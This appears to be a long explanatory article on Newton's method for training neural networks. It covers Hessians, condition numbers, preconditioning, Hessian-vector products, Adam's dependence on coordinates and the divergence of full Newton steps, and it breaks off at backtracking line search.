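# Newton's method in deep learning: when the Hessian replaces the learning rate and when it sends the step the wrong way

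## What are a gradient, a Hessian and a learning rate?

Newton's method finds a minimum of a function iteratively. At each step, it fits a quadratic with the same value, slope (the gradient) and curvature (the Hessian) as the function at the current point, then moves to where the quadratic is flat. This is the Newton–Raphson method for finding zeros, applied to the derivative. In deep learning, the function is a neural network's training loss. Gradient descent, the standard way to lower that loss, uses only the gradient and needs a separately chosen number, the learning rate, to set the length of each step. Newton's method gets the step length from the Hessian, so it doesn't need a learning rate if the loss is suitable. Neural network losses are often unsuitable because their curvature changes from place to place and is negative in some directions, so a Newton step can move the weights toward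 higher loss.

### The loss and its gradient

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a prediction, and θ is the list of all n weights. For each training example, a loss function returns a number that grows with the prediction's error. The training loss L(θ) is the average of these numbers over the training set. Grosse uses this set-up in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of university course notes. Since the data stay fixed, L depends only on the weights, and training is a search for a θ that makes L small.

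The gradient g is the vector of the n first derivatives of L, one for each weight. For a small change d in the weights,

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀd,

where gᵀd is the sum of each derivative times the change in its weight. Among all changes of the same small length, the one along g raises the loss most and the one along −g lowers it most. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output of the network back to its input, computes all n derivatives for a small multiple of the cost of evaluating the loss once. An average over millions of examples is still expensive, so in practice training programs estimate g from a small random batch of examples, a minibatch.

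Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − ηg, where g is the gradient and the positive number η is the learning rate. The linear approximation can't be used to choose η, because it keeps decreasing along the step, so a longer step always looks better. The gradient has units of loss per unit of weight and a step has units of weight, so η must have units of weight squared per unit of loss. These are the units of one divided by a second derivative, which the linear approximation leaves out. If the loss is multiplied by ten, the gradient also grows tenfold, so a learning rate that worked before must be divided by ten to give the same steps, although the minimum has not moved.

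### Too small and too large a rate on a parabola

The simplest loss with curvature is a parabola in one weight, L(w) = ½aw² with a positive. Its slope at w is aw, its second derivative is a everywhere, and its minimum lies at zero. One step of gradient descent gives

w ← w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w,

so every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor. With a = 4 and a start at w = 1, ten steps give the following.

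| Learning rate η | Factor 1 − 4η | Distance from the minimum after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 29 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves slowly toward the minimum. The best rate is 0.25, or 1/a, the inverse of the curvature a. Between 0.25 and 0.5, each step overshoots the minimum but still brings the weight closer to it. At 0.5, or 2/a, the weight alternates between 1 and −1 forever, and at higher rates each step takes it farther from the minimum.

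### The Hessian as curvature in many directions

The Hessian H is the n × n matrix of second derivatives of the loss L with respect to the n weights. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. For a smooth loss, H is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. H is also the derivative of the gradient g, so g(θ + d) ≈ g(θ) + Hd for small d. The curvature of the loss along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀHv. The loss curves upward along v if this number is positive and downward if it is negative.

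An eigenvector of H is a nonzero vector v that H only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that Hv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, uses these eigenvectors to write the quadratic form as dᵀHd = λ₁z₁² + … + λₙzₙ², where zᵢ is the component of d along the i-th unit eigenvector. This sum has no products of different components, so a quadratic loss is a sum of independent parabolas, one along each eigenvector, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of its parabola.

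The Hessian of L(x, y) = x² + xy + y² has 2 in both diagonal entries and 1 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1, so L curves three times as much along the first direction as along the second. The diagonal entries don't show this difference, because they give only the curvature along the coordinate axes, which is 2 for both.

Gradient descent on a quadratic reduces to n copies of the parabola above, all sharing the same η. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along eigenvector i by 1 − ηλᵢ. If all the eigenvalues are positive, η must stay below 2/λmax to converge, so the steepest direction limits how fast gradient descent can move along the flattest one. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, measures the effect on the valley 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², whose curvatures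 are 0.2 and 4. Starting from (−5, −2) with η = 0.1, gradient descent needs 228 steps to bring both coordinates within 1% of their starting distance from the minimum. With the best constant rate, 2/(λmin + λmax) ≈ 0.476, it needs 47. At η = 0.49 it needs 113, and at 0.5 it never gets that close.

The best learning rate would be η = 0.25 for the steep coordinate alone and η = 5 for the flat one. How far apart these rates are depends on the condition number κ = λmax/λmin, which is 20 in this valley. At the best constant rate, reducing the error to a fraction ε of its initial size takes about (κ/2) ln(1/ε) steps. For ε = 0.01, that is about 46 steps when κ = 20 and about 23,000 when κ = 10,000. Removing the factor κ requires changing the direction of the step, because no choice of η can remove it.

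### Minima, maxima and saddle points

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. The signs of the eigenvalues of H then determine its kind:

- if all are positive (H is positive definite), the point is a local minimum
- if all are negative (H is negative definite), it is a local maximum
- if both signs occur (H is indefinite), it is a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others
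- if some are zero and the rest share one sign, the second derivatives do not settle the matter. At w = 0 the functions w⁴, −w⁴ and w³ all have zero slope and zero curvature, yet the first has a minimum there, the second a maximum and the third neither.

Two weights are enough for a network to have a saddle point. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning uses a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. With input 1 and correct answer 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient is zero at a = b = 0, and the Hessian there has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it. Its eigenvalues are −1 along (1, 1) and +1 along (1, −1), and the opposite signs make the point a saddle. Changing either weight alone doesn't change the loss, but raising both together lowers it. The minima form the curve ab = 1. At each of them one eigenvalue is a² + b² and the other is zero, because moving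 along the curve doesn't change the loss. Such zero eigenvalues are common in networks with more weights than the task requires. According to Grosse, the Hessian during training usually has some positive eigenvalues, large and small, some negative ones of small magnitude, and a great many zeros.

Gradient descent does not generally get stuck at saddle points. Along an eigenvector with negative λ, the factor 1 − ηλ is greater than 1, so any displacement from the saddle grows at every step. On x² − y², the downward direction has curvature −2. With η = 0.1, a displacement of 0.01 in that direction grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and reaches 1 in 26 steps. If the downward curvature is a hundred times weaker, this takes about 2,300 steps. Gradient descent fails to escape only if the starting point has no component along the downward directions, which has probability zero for a random start.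 This matters when comparing it with Newton's method, because a plain gradient step is slow near a saddle but moves away from it.

### The quadratic model and the Newton step

Adding the curvature term to the linear approximation gives the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss around the current weights:

L(θ + d) ≈ L + gᵀd + ½dᵀHd,

with L, g and H all evaluated at θ. The right-hand side is the quadratic model. Its error shrinks faster than the square of the length of d, so it is reliable for short steps; how long a step it can support depends on how quickly H itself changes. To find where the model is flat, differentiate it with respect to d and set the result to zero:

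g + Hd = 0, and so d = −H⁻¹g.

This is the Newton step. It is uniquely defined only if H has an inverse, which means that no eigenvalue is zero. In one dimension, the step is minus the slope divided by the second derivative. In n dimensions, its component along eigenvector i is −gᵢ/λᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient's component along that eigenvector. Each of these directions therefore has its own learning rate, 1/λᵢ, which in the valley above is 5 for the flat coordinate and 0.25 for the steep one. The step also has the correct units without η, and multiplying the loss by ten doesn't change it because g and H both grow tenfold. If the loss is a quadratic with only positive curvature, the model is exact and one step reaches the minimum.

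Setting the model's derivative to zero finds a point of zero slope, which may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point. Nothing in the derivation requires the step to lower the loss. Lee therefore specifies that d is the unique minimiser of the model when H is positive definite. If H is negative definite, the step "jumps to a maximum" (TU Berlin lecture slides, *Newton Method & Steepest Descent*). If H is indefinite, the step leads to the model's saddle point.

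Researchers often describe Newton's method as a form of preconditioning. A preconditioner is a matrix P that multiplies the gradient before the step, making the update θ ← θ − ηPg. In plain gradient descent P is the identity matrix, and in Newton's method P = H⁻¹ and η = 1. Lee's general definition requires P to be positive definite. This guarantees that a small enough step reduces the loss whenever the gradient is nonzero, because to first order the update changes the loss by −ηgᵀPg, which is then negative. The matrix H⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as H and eigenvalues 1/λᵢ, so it is positive definite when H is, but not when any eigenvalue of H is negative.

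Preconditioners that need less computation keep only part of the curvature. Dividing each component of the gradient by the matching diagonal entry of H cuts the valley run from 47 steps to 7, at η = 0.5. This works because the valley lies along the coordinate axes. If the valley is rotated by 45 degrees, both diagonal entries become 2.1, so the division rescales all components equally and the condition number stays at 20.

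### Using a Hessian that is too large to store

The Hessian of a network with n weights has n² entries. For the 25-weight network in one *Dive into Deep Learning* experiment, that is 625 numbers, which a laptop can compute. For a billion weights, it is 10¹⁸ numbers, which take up four million terabytes at four bytes each. Because the matrix is symmetric, only about half of them need to be stored, but that is still two million terabytes. Rahimi (2026), in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert*, notes that such a matrix is too large to store or invert even in the largest data centers, and that the number of operations needed to solve a linear system with it by standard methods grows as n³.

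The Newton step does not require the matrix itself, however. It requires a solution of Hd = −g, and there are methods of solving linear systems that only ever multiply the matrix by vectors. Such a product, Hv, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Two gradients are enough to estimate it:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε,

for a small number ε. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, apply this formula to language models of up to about 120 billion weights. In their accounting one product costs two gradient evaluations plus some vector arithmetic that grows only linearly with the number of weights. The choice of ε involves a compromise, since the error of the formula grows as ε² while the rounding error grows as 1/ε. They put the typical error at the best ε at around 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic, but at around 10⁻²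 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, avoids the compromise by differentiating the gradient computation along v instead of taking a difference. This gives Hv exactly, up to rounding, in time and memory proportional to n. One way to program it uses an identity from *The Autodiff Cookbook* in JAX's documentation: for a fixed v, Hv is the gradient of the single number gᵀv. Software that can differentiate a loss can differentiate that number too, and the code takes two lines. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts timed Hessian-vector products on an image network (ResNet34), a vision transformer and the language model BERT. In JAX, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient for all three. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the vision transformer and BERT, which the benchmark tentatively attributes to the immaturity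 of the PyTorch functions involved.

One Hessian-vector product takes little compute, but a Newton step needs many. The usual solver is the conjugate gradient method, which uses one product per round and, in exact arithmetic, finishes after at most n rounds. A billion rounds would be impractical, so programs stop after a few dozen with an approximate answer. A larger condition number means more rounds are needed for the same accuracy. The standard method also requires H to be positive definite. For other Hessians, Pearlmutter suggests minimising the squared length of Hd + g, but this squares the condition number, for example from 20 to 400.

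Rahimi avoids the repeated products by using the layered structure of a network to solve the system directly, after adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to H because H is in general not invertible. The number of operations grows linearly with the number of layers, but with the cube of the number of weights or activations in a layer, whichever is larger. A single fully connected layer from 1,000 units to 1,000 units has a million weights, so it would take about 10¹⁸ operations. The method therefore suits deep, narrow networks, whereas modern ones are typically shallow and wide. Rahimi leaves the training experiments to a later article.

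## Why does Newton's method need no learning rate on a quadratic loss?

A Newton step takes many Hessian-vector products, whereas a gradient step takes a single gradient. On a quadratic loss with positive curvature, the extra work buys an exact answer: one step reaches the minimum and there is nothing to tune. If the lowest value of the loss is zero, any such quadratic has the form

L(θ) = ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*),

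where θ* is the minimum and H is a positive-definite matrix that is the same everywhere.

### One learning rate for all directions

Let e = θ − θ* be the error in the weights. The gradient is g = He, so a step of gradient descent gives

e ← e − ηHe = (I − ηH)e,

where I is the identity matrix. Because Hvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, this multiplies cᵢ, the component of e along the unit eigenvector vᵢ, by the factor 1 − ηλᵢ given earlier. After t steps the loss is

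½ Σ λᵢ(1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗcᵢ²,

with the cᵢ taken at the start.

The steepest component stops shrinking at η = 2/λmax, where its factor reaches −1. Below that ceiling, the slowest component decides the speed. It is always the flattest direction, with factor 1 − ηλmin, or the steepest, whose factor has size ηλmax − 1 once the step overshoots. Raising η shrinks the first number and increases the second, so the best constant rate makes them equal:

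1 − ηλmin = ηλmax − 1, and so η = 2/(λmax + λmin).

With this learning rate, both factors equal (λmax − λmin)/(λmax + λmin), or (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). For large κ this is about 1 − 2/κ, so the number of steps grows in proportion to κ.

The best rate is also close to the ceiling of 2/λmax. It is κ/(κ + 1) times the ceiling, or 95% of it for κ = 20 and 99.99% for κ = 10,000. Computing the best rate requires both the smallest and largest eigenvalues. According to course notes from the École normale supérieure in Paris, the smallest is unknown in practice, but for linear regression the data give an upper bound on the largest. A cautious choice is η = 1/λmax, which needs about twice as many steps as the best rate. In the valley 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², it needs 90 steps instead of 47.

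Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, speeds up convergence, but convergence still slows as κ grows. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article in the online journal Distill, shows that with the best η and β, each step in the long run multiplies the error by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). For κ = 10,000, reducing the error to 1% of its starting value takes roughly 230 steps instead of 23,000. But there are now two numbers to choose, η and β, and the formulas for both contain λmin and λmax.

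### How the inverse Hessian removes the conflict

The gradient's component along vᵢ is λᵢcᵢ, which is the distance to the minimum multiplied by the curvature. Newton's method gives each direction its own rate, 1/λᵢ, and so leaves cᵢ, the distance itself. With a learning rate η, the Newton update is therefore

e ← e − ηH⁻¹He = (1 − η)e.

Because the eigenvalues cancel, each step multiplies every component of the error by the same factor, 1 − η. At η = 1 the error is zero after one step, whatever the condition number κ is. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, describe this as reducing the spread of the eigenvalues from κ to 1. The algebra would also hold with negative eigenvalues, but θ* would then be a saddle point or a maximum.

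In the valley, the gradient at (−5, −2) is (−1, −8). Gradient descent moves in the direction (1, 8), 61 degrees away from the direction of the minimum. At its best learning rate, the first of its 47 steps crosses the valley floor and lands at (−4.52, 1.81), and the loss falls only from 10.5 to 8.6. Newton's method divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, 0.2 and 4 respectively, to get (−5, −2). Subtracting this from the current position gives (0, 0), the minimum.

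In their Georgia Tech lecture notes, *Newton's Method*, Davenport and Romberg call the update with η = 1 a pure Newton step because there is no step size to choose. On every positive-definite quadratic, any other η between 0 and 2 also converges, but more slowly. With η = 0.5, the distance to the minimum falls below 1% of its starting value in seven steps.

The one-step result depends on having the right H. Suppose a program has the right eigenvectors but estimates an eigenvalue λ as λ̂. A full step then multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − λ/λ̂. An overestimate slows convergence, so if λ̂ is twice λ, each step only halves the error. If λ̂ is half λ, the factor is −1 and the weights jump back and forth forever along that direction. If λ̂ is even smaller, they diverge.

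### Linear regression

Linear regression is the most familiar loss that is exactly quadratic. Put the inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the correct answers in a vector y. The predictions are Xw, and the squared-error loss is L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖². Its gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y) and its Hessian is XᵀX, so a full Newton step from any w leads to

w − (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Xw − y) = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The starting point cancels, so one Newton step from any weights solves XᵀXw = Xᵀy, the normal equations that statistics textbooks use to fit a linear regression. The step requires XᵀX to have an inverse, which it lacks if one input feature is a linear combination of the others.

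A straight line fitted to the three points (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6) has two weights, an intercept and a slope. The Hessian has rows (3, 3) and (3, 5). Starting from (0, 0), the gradient is (−9, −14) and the Newton step leads to an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 2.5. Starting from (10, −10), the gradient is (−9, −34) and the step leads to the same line.

The condition number here is about 8.5. If the inputs are years and are entered as 2000, 2001 and 2002 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the data and the best line are the same, but the condition number rises to about 2.4 × 10¹³, and gradient descent would need about 55 trillion steps to reduce the error to 1%. If the years are counted from the middle one, as −1, 0 and 1, the condition number is 1.5 and three steps are enough. Newton's method takes one step in all three cases in exact arithmetic, but on a computer that keeps about 16 digits, a condition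 number of 10¹³ can make 13 of them inaccurate.

Reaching the exact minimum at once isn't always an advantage. Gradient descent fits the directions of high curvature first. *Why Momentum Really Works* uses polynomial regression to show that the slow, low-curvature directions are also the most sensitive to noise in the data. Stopping gradient descent early leaves much of that noise out of the fit, while a full Newton step fits every direction completely, including the noisy ones.

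### The units of the step

A fixed rate also suits Newton's method because H⁻¹g already has the same units as the weights. The η in front of it is therefore a pure number, and the same value can work for two problems with quite different scales. The gradient doesn't have the same units as the weights, so the effect of a rate of 0.1 in gradient descent depends on the loss.

In *ADADELTA*, Zeiler (2012) based a training method on this mismatch. Zeiler also applied the argument to AdaGrad, an earlier method that divides each component of the gradient by the root of the sum of its past squares. That ratio has no units, so AdaGrad's η must have the units of a weight. ADADELTA multiplies the gradient by the typical size of recent updates and divides it by the typical size of recent gradients, so its step has the units of a Newton step without requiring a Hessian.

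Zeiler tested ADADELTA on a network that recognised handwritten digits. After six passes through the data, the error rate of stochastic gradient descent ranged from 2.3% to 58% as the learning rate went from 1 down to 0.0001. ADADELTA's error rate stayed between 1.8% and 2.6% while a small constant in its formula varied by a factor of a million. The units in ADADELTA's formula are not quite consistent, though, because Zeiler adds that constant to both the average squared update and the average squared gradient, which have different units.

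Correct units do not single out the value 1, since 0.5 is a pure number too. Changing coordinates does single it out.

### The same path in any linear coordinates

Changing the units of a weight multiplies it by a constant. A general linear change of coordinates, θ = Aφ with A any invertible matrix, can also mix the weights. By the chain rule, the loss as a function of φ has gradient Aᵀg and Hessian AᵀHA. Taking a step in φ and converting the result back to θ gives

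- for Newton's method, A[φ − η(AᵀHA)⁻¹Aᵀg] = θ − ηH⁻¹g
- for gradient descent, A[φ − ηAᵀg] = θ − ηAAᵀg.

The first result is the Newton step in θ, and A does not appear in it. The second is the gradient descent step in θ only if AAᵀ is the identity, which means A is a rotation or a reflection. *Unnatural Algorithms in Machine Learning* (2023) reaches the same classification and adds shifts of the origin, which affect neither method. Lecture notes from MIT's *Nonlinear Optimization* explain that a full Newton step is unaffected by A because it moves to the minimum of the quadratic model, a point that depends on the function and not on the coordinates.

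In the valley, replacing x₁ by √20 u turns the loss into 2u² + 2x₂². Both curvatures are now 4, and gradient descent with η = 0.25 reaches the minimum in one step. Replacing x₁ by u/10 instead raises the condition number to 2,000, and gradient descent needs about 4,600 steps. In the regression on years, moving the zero of the calendar is also a linear change of variables, here the intercept and slope.

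The second formula also shows that gradient descent in φ is the same as gradient descent in θ with preconditioner AAᵀ. If AAᵀ = H⁻¹, this is Newton's method. For the symmetric choice of A, the Hessian in φ is the identity matrix, so the curvature λ is 1 in every direction and the best learning rate, 1/λ, is also 1.

This algebra holds wherever H has an inverse, even if the loss is not quadratic, so no linear rescaling of the weights will correct a Newton step that goes wrong.

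*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) shows that a preconditioned step of finite length is in general only approximately invariant under nonlinear changes of variables. For example, the loss ½(w − 1)² is quadratic in w, so a Newton step from w = 2 reaches the minimum at w = 1. If we substitute w = eᵘ, the loss is not quadratic in u, and a Newton step in u from the same point leads to w ≈ 1.43.

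Adam, a standard optimiser in deep learning, is not even invariant to a change of units. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If a change of units makes a gradient ten times larger, this ratio stays the same, but the step should become ten times smaller. *Preconditioned Norms* (2025) tests the effect on a small two-layer network by multiplying each input feature by a random factor between about 1/22,000 and 22,000. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, ended with a higher training loss and lower test accuracy on the rescaled data than on the original. A version that omits the square root, and so scales correctly, followed almost the same curve on both datasets. To get this result, the experiment used 64-bit arithmetic and reduced the small constant that prevents division by zero from the usual 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴⁰.

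### Why a diagonal preconditioner depends on the axes

A method that divides the gradient by a curvature matrix B follows the same path after the change of coordinates θ = Aφ if the matrix it computes in the new coordinates is AᵀBA. The full Hessian transforms this way. Its diagonal does too when A only rescales the axes, because each entry Hᵢᵢ becomes aᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. When A is a rotation, AᵀBA generally has off-diagonal entries, which a diagonal matrix can't reproduce. *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) proves that the full versions of approximate Newton methods are invariant to every invertible linear map, and the diagonal versions to rescaling.

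On the original valley, dividing the gradient by the Hessian's diagonal is the same as Newton's method and takes one step at η = 1. The 45-degree rotation makes both diagonal entries 2.1 and both off-diagonal entries 1.9, up to sign. The curvatures are still 2.1 − 1.9 = 0.2 and 2.1 + 1.9 = 4, but the difference between them now comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries, which the preconditioner ignores. Dividing by 2.1 is gradient descent at its best constant rate, so it takes 47 steps again.

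Much smaller rotations also make diagonal preconditioning less effective. The table gives the condition number that remains after preconditioning and the number of steps needed to reach 1% at the best constant learning rate.

| Rotation of the valley | Remaining condition number | Steps to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 3.9 | 9 |
| 20° | 9.4 | 22 |
| 30° | 15.5 | 36 |
| 45° | 20 | 47 |

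Newton's method takes one step at every angle.

Adam's preconditioner uses squared gradients instead of the Hessian, but it is also diagonal and depends on the axes in the same way. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares matrix-fitting runs that start from the same point in different coordinates. After conversion back to the original coordinates, Adam's weights agreed to within rounding error if the coordinate change only reordered the axes or flipped their signs. Under general rotations, they differed by up to 91% of their size within 40 steps. Gradient descent's weights agreed to within rounding error in both cases. The rotations changed Adam's solution but did not make it systematically worse, because no basis is better than another on average in that problem.

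When training a language model, Adam's performance depends on the choice of coordinates. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam did significantly worse when training GPT-2, with 125 million weights, in rotated coordinates than in the ordinary ones. A full rotation matrix of that size would be too large to apply, so the experiment built a rotation from random reorderings of the weights and small rotations of blocks. Adam's success therefore depends partly on how the network's weights line up with the loss, an alignment Newton's method does not need. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that a change of basis computed from the gradients can make Adam insensitive to rotations. This change of basis requires information about how the weights interact, which a diagonal matrix leaves out.

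## When does the full Newton step fail on a convex loss that is not quadratic?

If every eigenvalue of H is positive and g is not zero, the Newton step d = −H⁻¹g is a descent direction, meaning gᵀd is negative and a short enough move along d lowers the loss. The full step may still go too far. Convex losses, which never curve downward, therefore let us study the length of the step separately from its direction.

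### Why the error is squared near a minimum

Take a loss f of one weight x, with its minimum at x* and f″ positive, and let e = x − x* be the error. The slope at the minimum is zero, so a Taylor expansion of f′ around x gives

0 = f′(x*) = f′(x) − e f″(x) + ½e² f‴(ξ),

for some point ξ between x* and x. Dividing by f″(x) and rearranging, as Dive into Deep Learning does, gives the error after a full step:

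e_new = e − f′(x)/f″(x) = e² · f‴(ξ)/(2f″(x)).

On a quadratic, f‴ is zero, so one full Newton step reaches the minimum. On other losses, the new error is the square of the old error e times a ratio that measures how fast the curvature changes. If that ratio has size at most c around the minimum, then |e_new| ≤ ce², so a full step is guaranteed to shrink the error when |e| is below 1/c. Doubling f‴ while f″ stays the same halves this guaranteed distance.

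An exercise in RWTH Aachen's *Tutorial 12* (2016) uses f(x) = x − log x, defined for positive x, with its minimum at 1. The full Newton step moves x to 2x − x², which changes the error from e to −e². Starting at 1.5, the errors are 0.5, −0.25, −0.0625, −0.0039 and −0.000015. This is quadratic convergence: the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step, whereas gradient descent typically adds about the same number each time. But from 2.5, the Newton step moves to −1.25, where the loss is undefined.

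With many weights, the standard theorem comes from Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*. As restated by Chen (2023), in *Basic Newton's Method*, it has three conditions:

- the gradient is zero at θ* and the Hessian there is positive definite
- the Hessian is Lipschitz continuous near θ*, which means that moving the weights a distance r changes it by at most Mr, for some constant M
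- the starting point is close enough to θ*.

Full Newton steps then converge quadratically to θ*, and the length of the gradient converges quadratically to zero. Farina (2024), in *Hessians, preconditioning, and Newton's method*, quantifies "close enough" as a distance of λmin/(2M), where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at θ*.

The proof compares two curvatures. The gradient at θ equals H̄e, where e = θ − θ* and H̄ is the average Hessian along the line from θ* to θ. A full step therefore leaves the error

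e − H⁻¹H̄e = H⁻¹(H − H̄)e.

Points on the line are on average ½‖e‖ away from θ, so H − H̄ has size at most ½M‖e‖. When θ is within λmin/(2M) of θ*, H differs from the Hessian at θ* by at most λmin/2, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least λmin/2 and H⁻¹ has size at most 2/λmin. Multiplying the two bounds gives ‖e_new‖ ≤ (M/λmin)‖e‖². Within that distance, the step at least halves the error, so the weights stay there and the same bound applies to the next step.

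Without positive curvature at the minimum, full steps can still converge, but more slowly. Amir Beck's lecture slides on Newton's method give the example 100x⁴ + 0.01y⁴, whose Hessian is zero at the minimum. Each Newton step multiplies both coordinates by 2/3, so the error shrinks by a constant factor instead of being squared. Newton's method still took 17 steps, compared with 14,612 for gradient descent with a line search, because the factor 2/3 does not depend on the coefficients 100 and 0.01.

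### Two losses on which the full step diverges

The loss √(1 + x²) looks like a parabola near zero and like |x| far away. Its slope is x/(1 + x²)^½ and its curvature is 1/(1 + x²)^(3/2), which is positive everywhere. The slope divided by the curvature is x(1 + x²), so the full step gives

x → x − x(1 + x²) = −x³.

The weight converges to the minimum if it starts between −1 and 1 and diverges if it starts farther from zero. If it starts at exactly 1, it alternates between 1 and −1. Beck started a two-weight version at (1, 1). The loss stayed near its starting value for about 30 steps while rounding errors tripled at each step, and then the weights converged to the minimum.

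The loss log cosh x has the same general shape, with slope tanh x and curvature 1/cosh² x. Its full step is

x → x − ½ sinh 2x.

A full Newton step moves the weight to the same distance on the other side of the minimum when sinh 2x = 4x. The forum thread *Newton-Raphson algorithm for the root of tanh* solves this equation and gets a threshold of about 1.08866. Runs that start on opposite sides of this threshold soon move apart.

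| Step | √(1 + x²) from 0.9 | √(1 + x²) from 1.1 | log cosh x from 1.0 | log cosh x from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | −0.729 | −1.331 | −0.813 | −1.129 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 2.358 | 0.409 | 1.234 |
| 3 | −0.058 | −13.1 | −0.047 | −1.695 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 2,253 | 0.00007 | 5.715 |
| 5 | −8 × 10⁻¹² | −1.1 × 10¹⁰ | −2 × 10⁻¹³ | −23,000 |

The runs that converge do so faster than quadratically. Both losses are symmetric, so f‴ is zero at the minimum and each step leaves an error proportional to the cube of the previous one.

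Every step in the table points toward the minimum. The divergent ones are too long because the curvature at the current point is much lower than the curvature on the way to the minimum. In one dimension, a full step multiplies the error by 1 − f̄″/f″(x) (the formula from the proof), where f̄″ is the average curvature between x* and x. The weight ends up farther from x* if the curvature at x is less than half that average. For √(1 + x²) at x = 1, the curvature is 0.354, half the average of 0.707.

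If the curvature rises away from the minimum, the full step is too short instead, which is harmless. Dive into Deep Learning runs Newton's method on cosh(x/2) from x = 10. The steps take x to about 8.0, 6.0, 4.0, 2.1, 0.5 and 0.01, without crossing the minimum at 0.

Farina's distance λmin/(2M) is 0.58 for √(1 + x²) and 0.65 for log cosh x, about 60% of the true threshold for each of these divergent examples. A method that uses the third derivative can start farther away and still converge. *Higher-Order Newton Methods with Polynomial Work per Iteration* (2023) adds the cubic term to the model, plus a fourth-power term that keeps the model convex. On √(1 + x²), this method converges from any start within about 3.407 of the minimum.

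A smaller constant learning rate widens the range of starting points from which Newton's method converges, but the range stays finite. On √(1 + x²), a Newton step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − η(1 + x²), so the method converges only if it starts with |x| < √(2/η − 1), which is about 4.4 for η = 0.1. *Gradient Regularized Newton Boosting Trees with Global Convergence* (2026) proves that for every fixed η there is a distance beyond which each step at least doubles |x|. A smaller rate also slows convergence near the minimum, where η = 0.1 shrinks the error by only 10% per step.

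### Confident mistakes in logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a label y that is either 0 or 1. It computes a score z from the input and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that y = 1. The loss is −log p if y = 1 and −log(1 − p) if y = 0. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) derives the gradient and Hessian for the weights. With respect to z, the loss has slope p − y and curvature p(1 − p).

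Suppose the label is 1 but the model gives it a probability p of only 0.01. The slope of the loss is −0.99, almost as steep as it can be, while the curvature is only 0.0099. The Newton step for this example alone is the size of the slope divided by the curvature, which equals 1/p, so it raises the score by 100. A rise of 9.2 would be enough to bring the probability to 0.99. A confident correct prediction has just as little curvature, but its slope is also small, so the step at p = 0.99 is only 1.01.

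The long step does no harm if the training set contains only that example, because the loss keeps falling as the score rises. Overshooting matters when other examples push the score in the opposite direction. The smallest such training set contains one input twice, once with each label. The average loss is then log cosh(z/2) + log 2, which is the log cosh example with x = z/2. Its minimum is at z = 0, where p = ½. Full steps diverge if the starting score is more than about 2.18 from zero, which means the model gives one label a probability above about 90%. A full step from z = 10 lands at about −11,000.

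Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification with many classes, has the same property. Its gradient with respect to the scores is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The Hessian is diag(p) − ppᵀ. If the network gives nearly all the probability to a wrong class, the gradient has length close to √2, but every entry of the Hessian is close to zero.

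Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, keeps the curvature of a convex loss above a positive minimum, but this doesn't guarantee that Newton's method converges. Adding 0.005x² to log cosh x makes the curvature at least 0.01 everywhere. From x = 5, the full step now leads to −98, and after that the weight alternates between about 100 and −100 forever.

### Backtracking line search

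Since the direction is right, the simplest repair is to try shorter steps along it. Backtracking line search starts with η = 1 and multiplies η by a fixed β between 0 and 1, often ½, until

L(θ + ηd) ≤ L(θ) + αη gᵀd.

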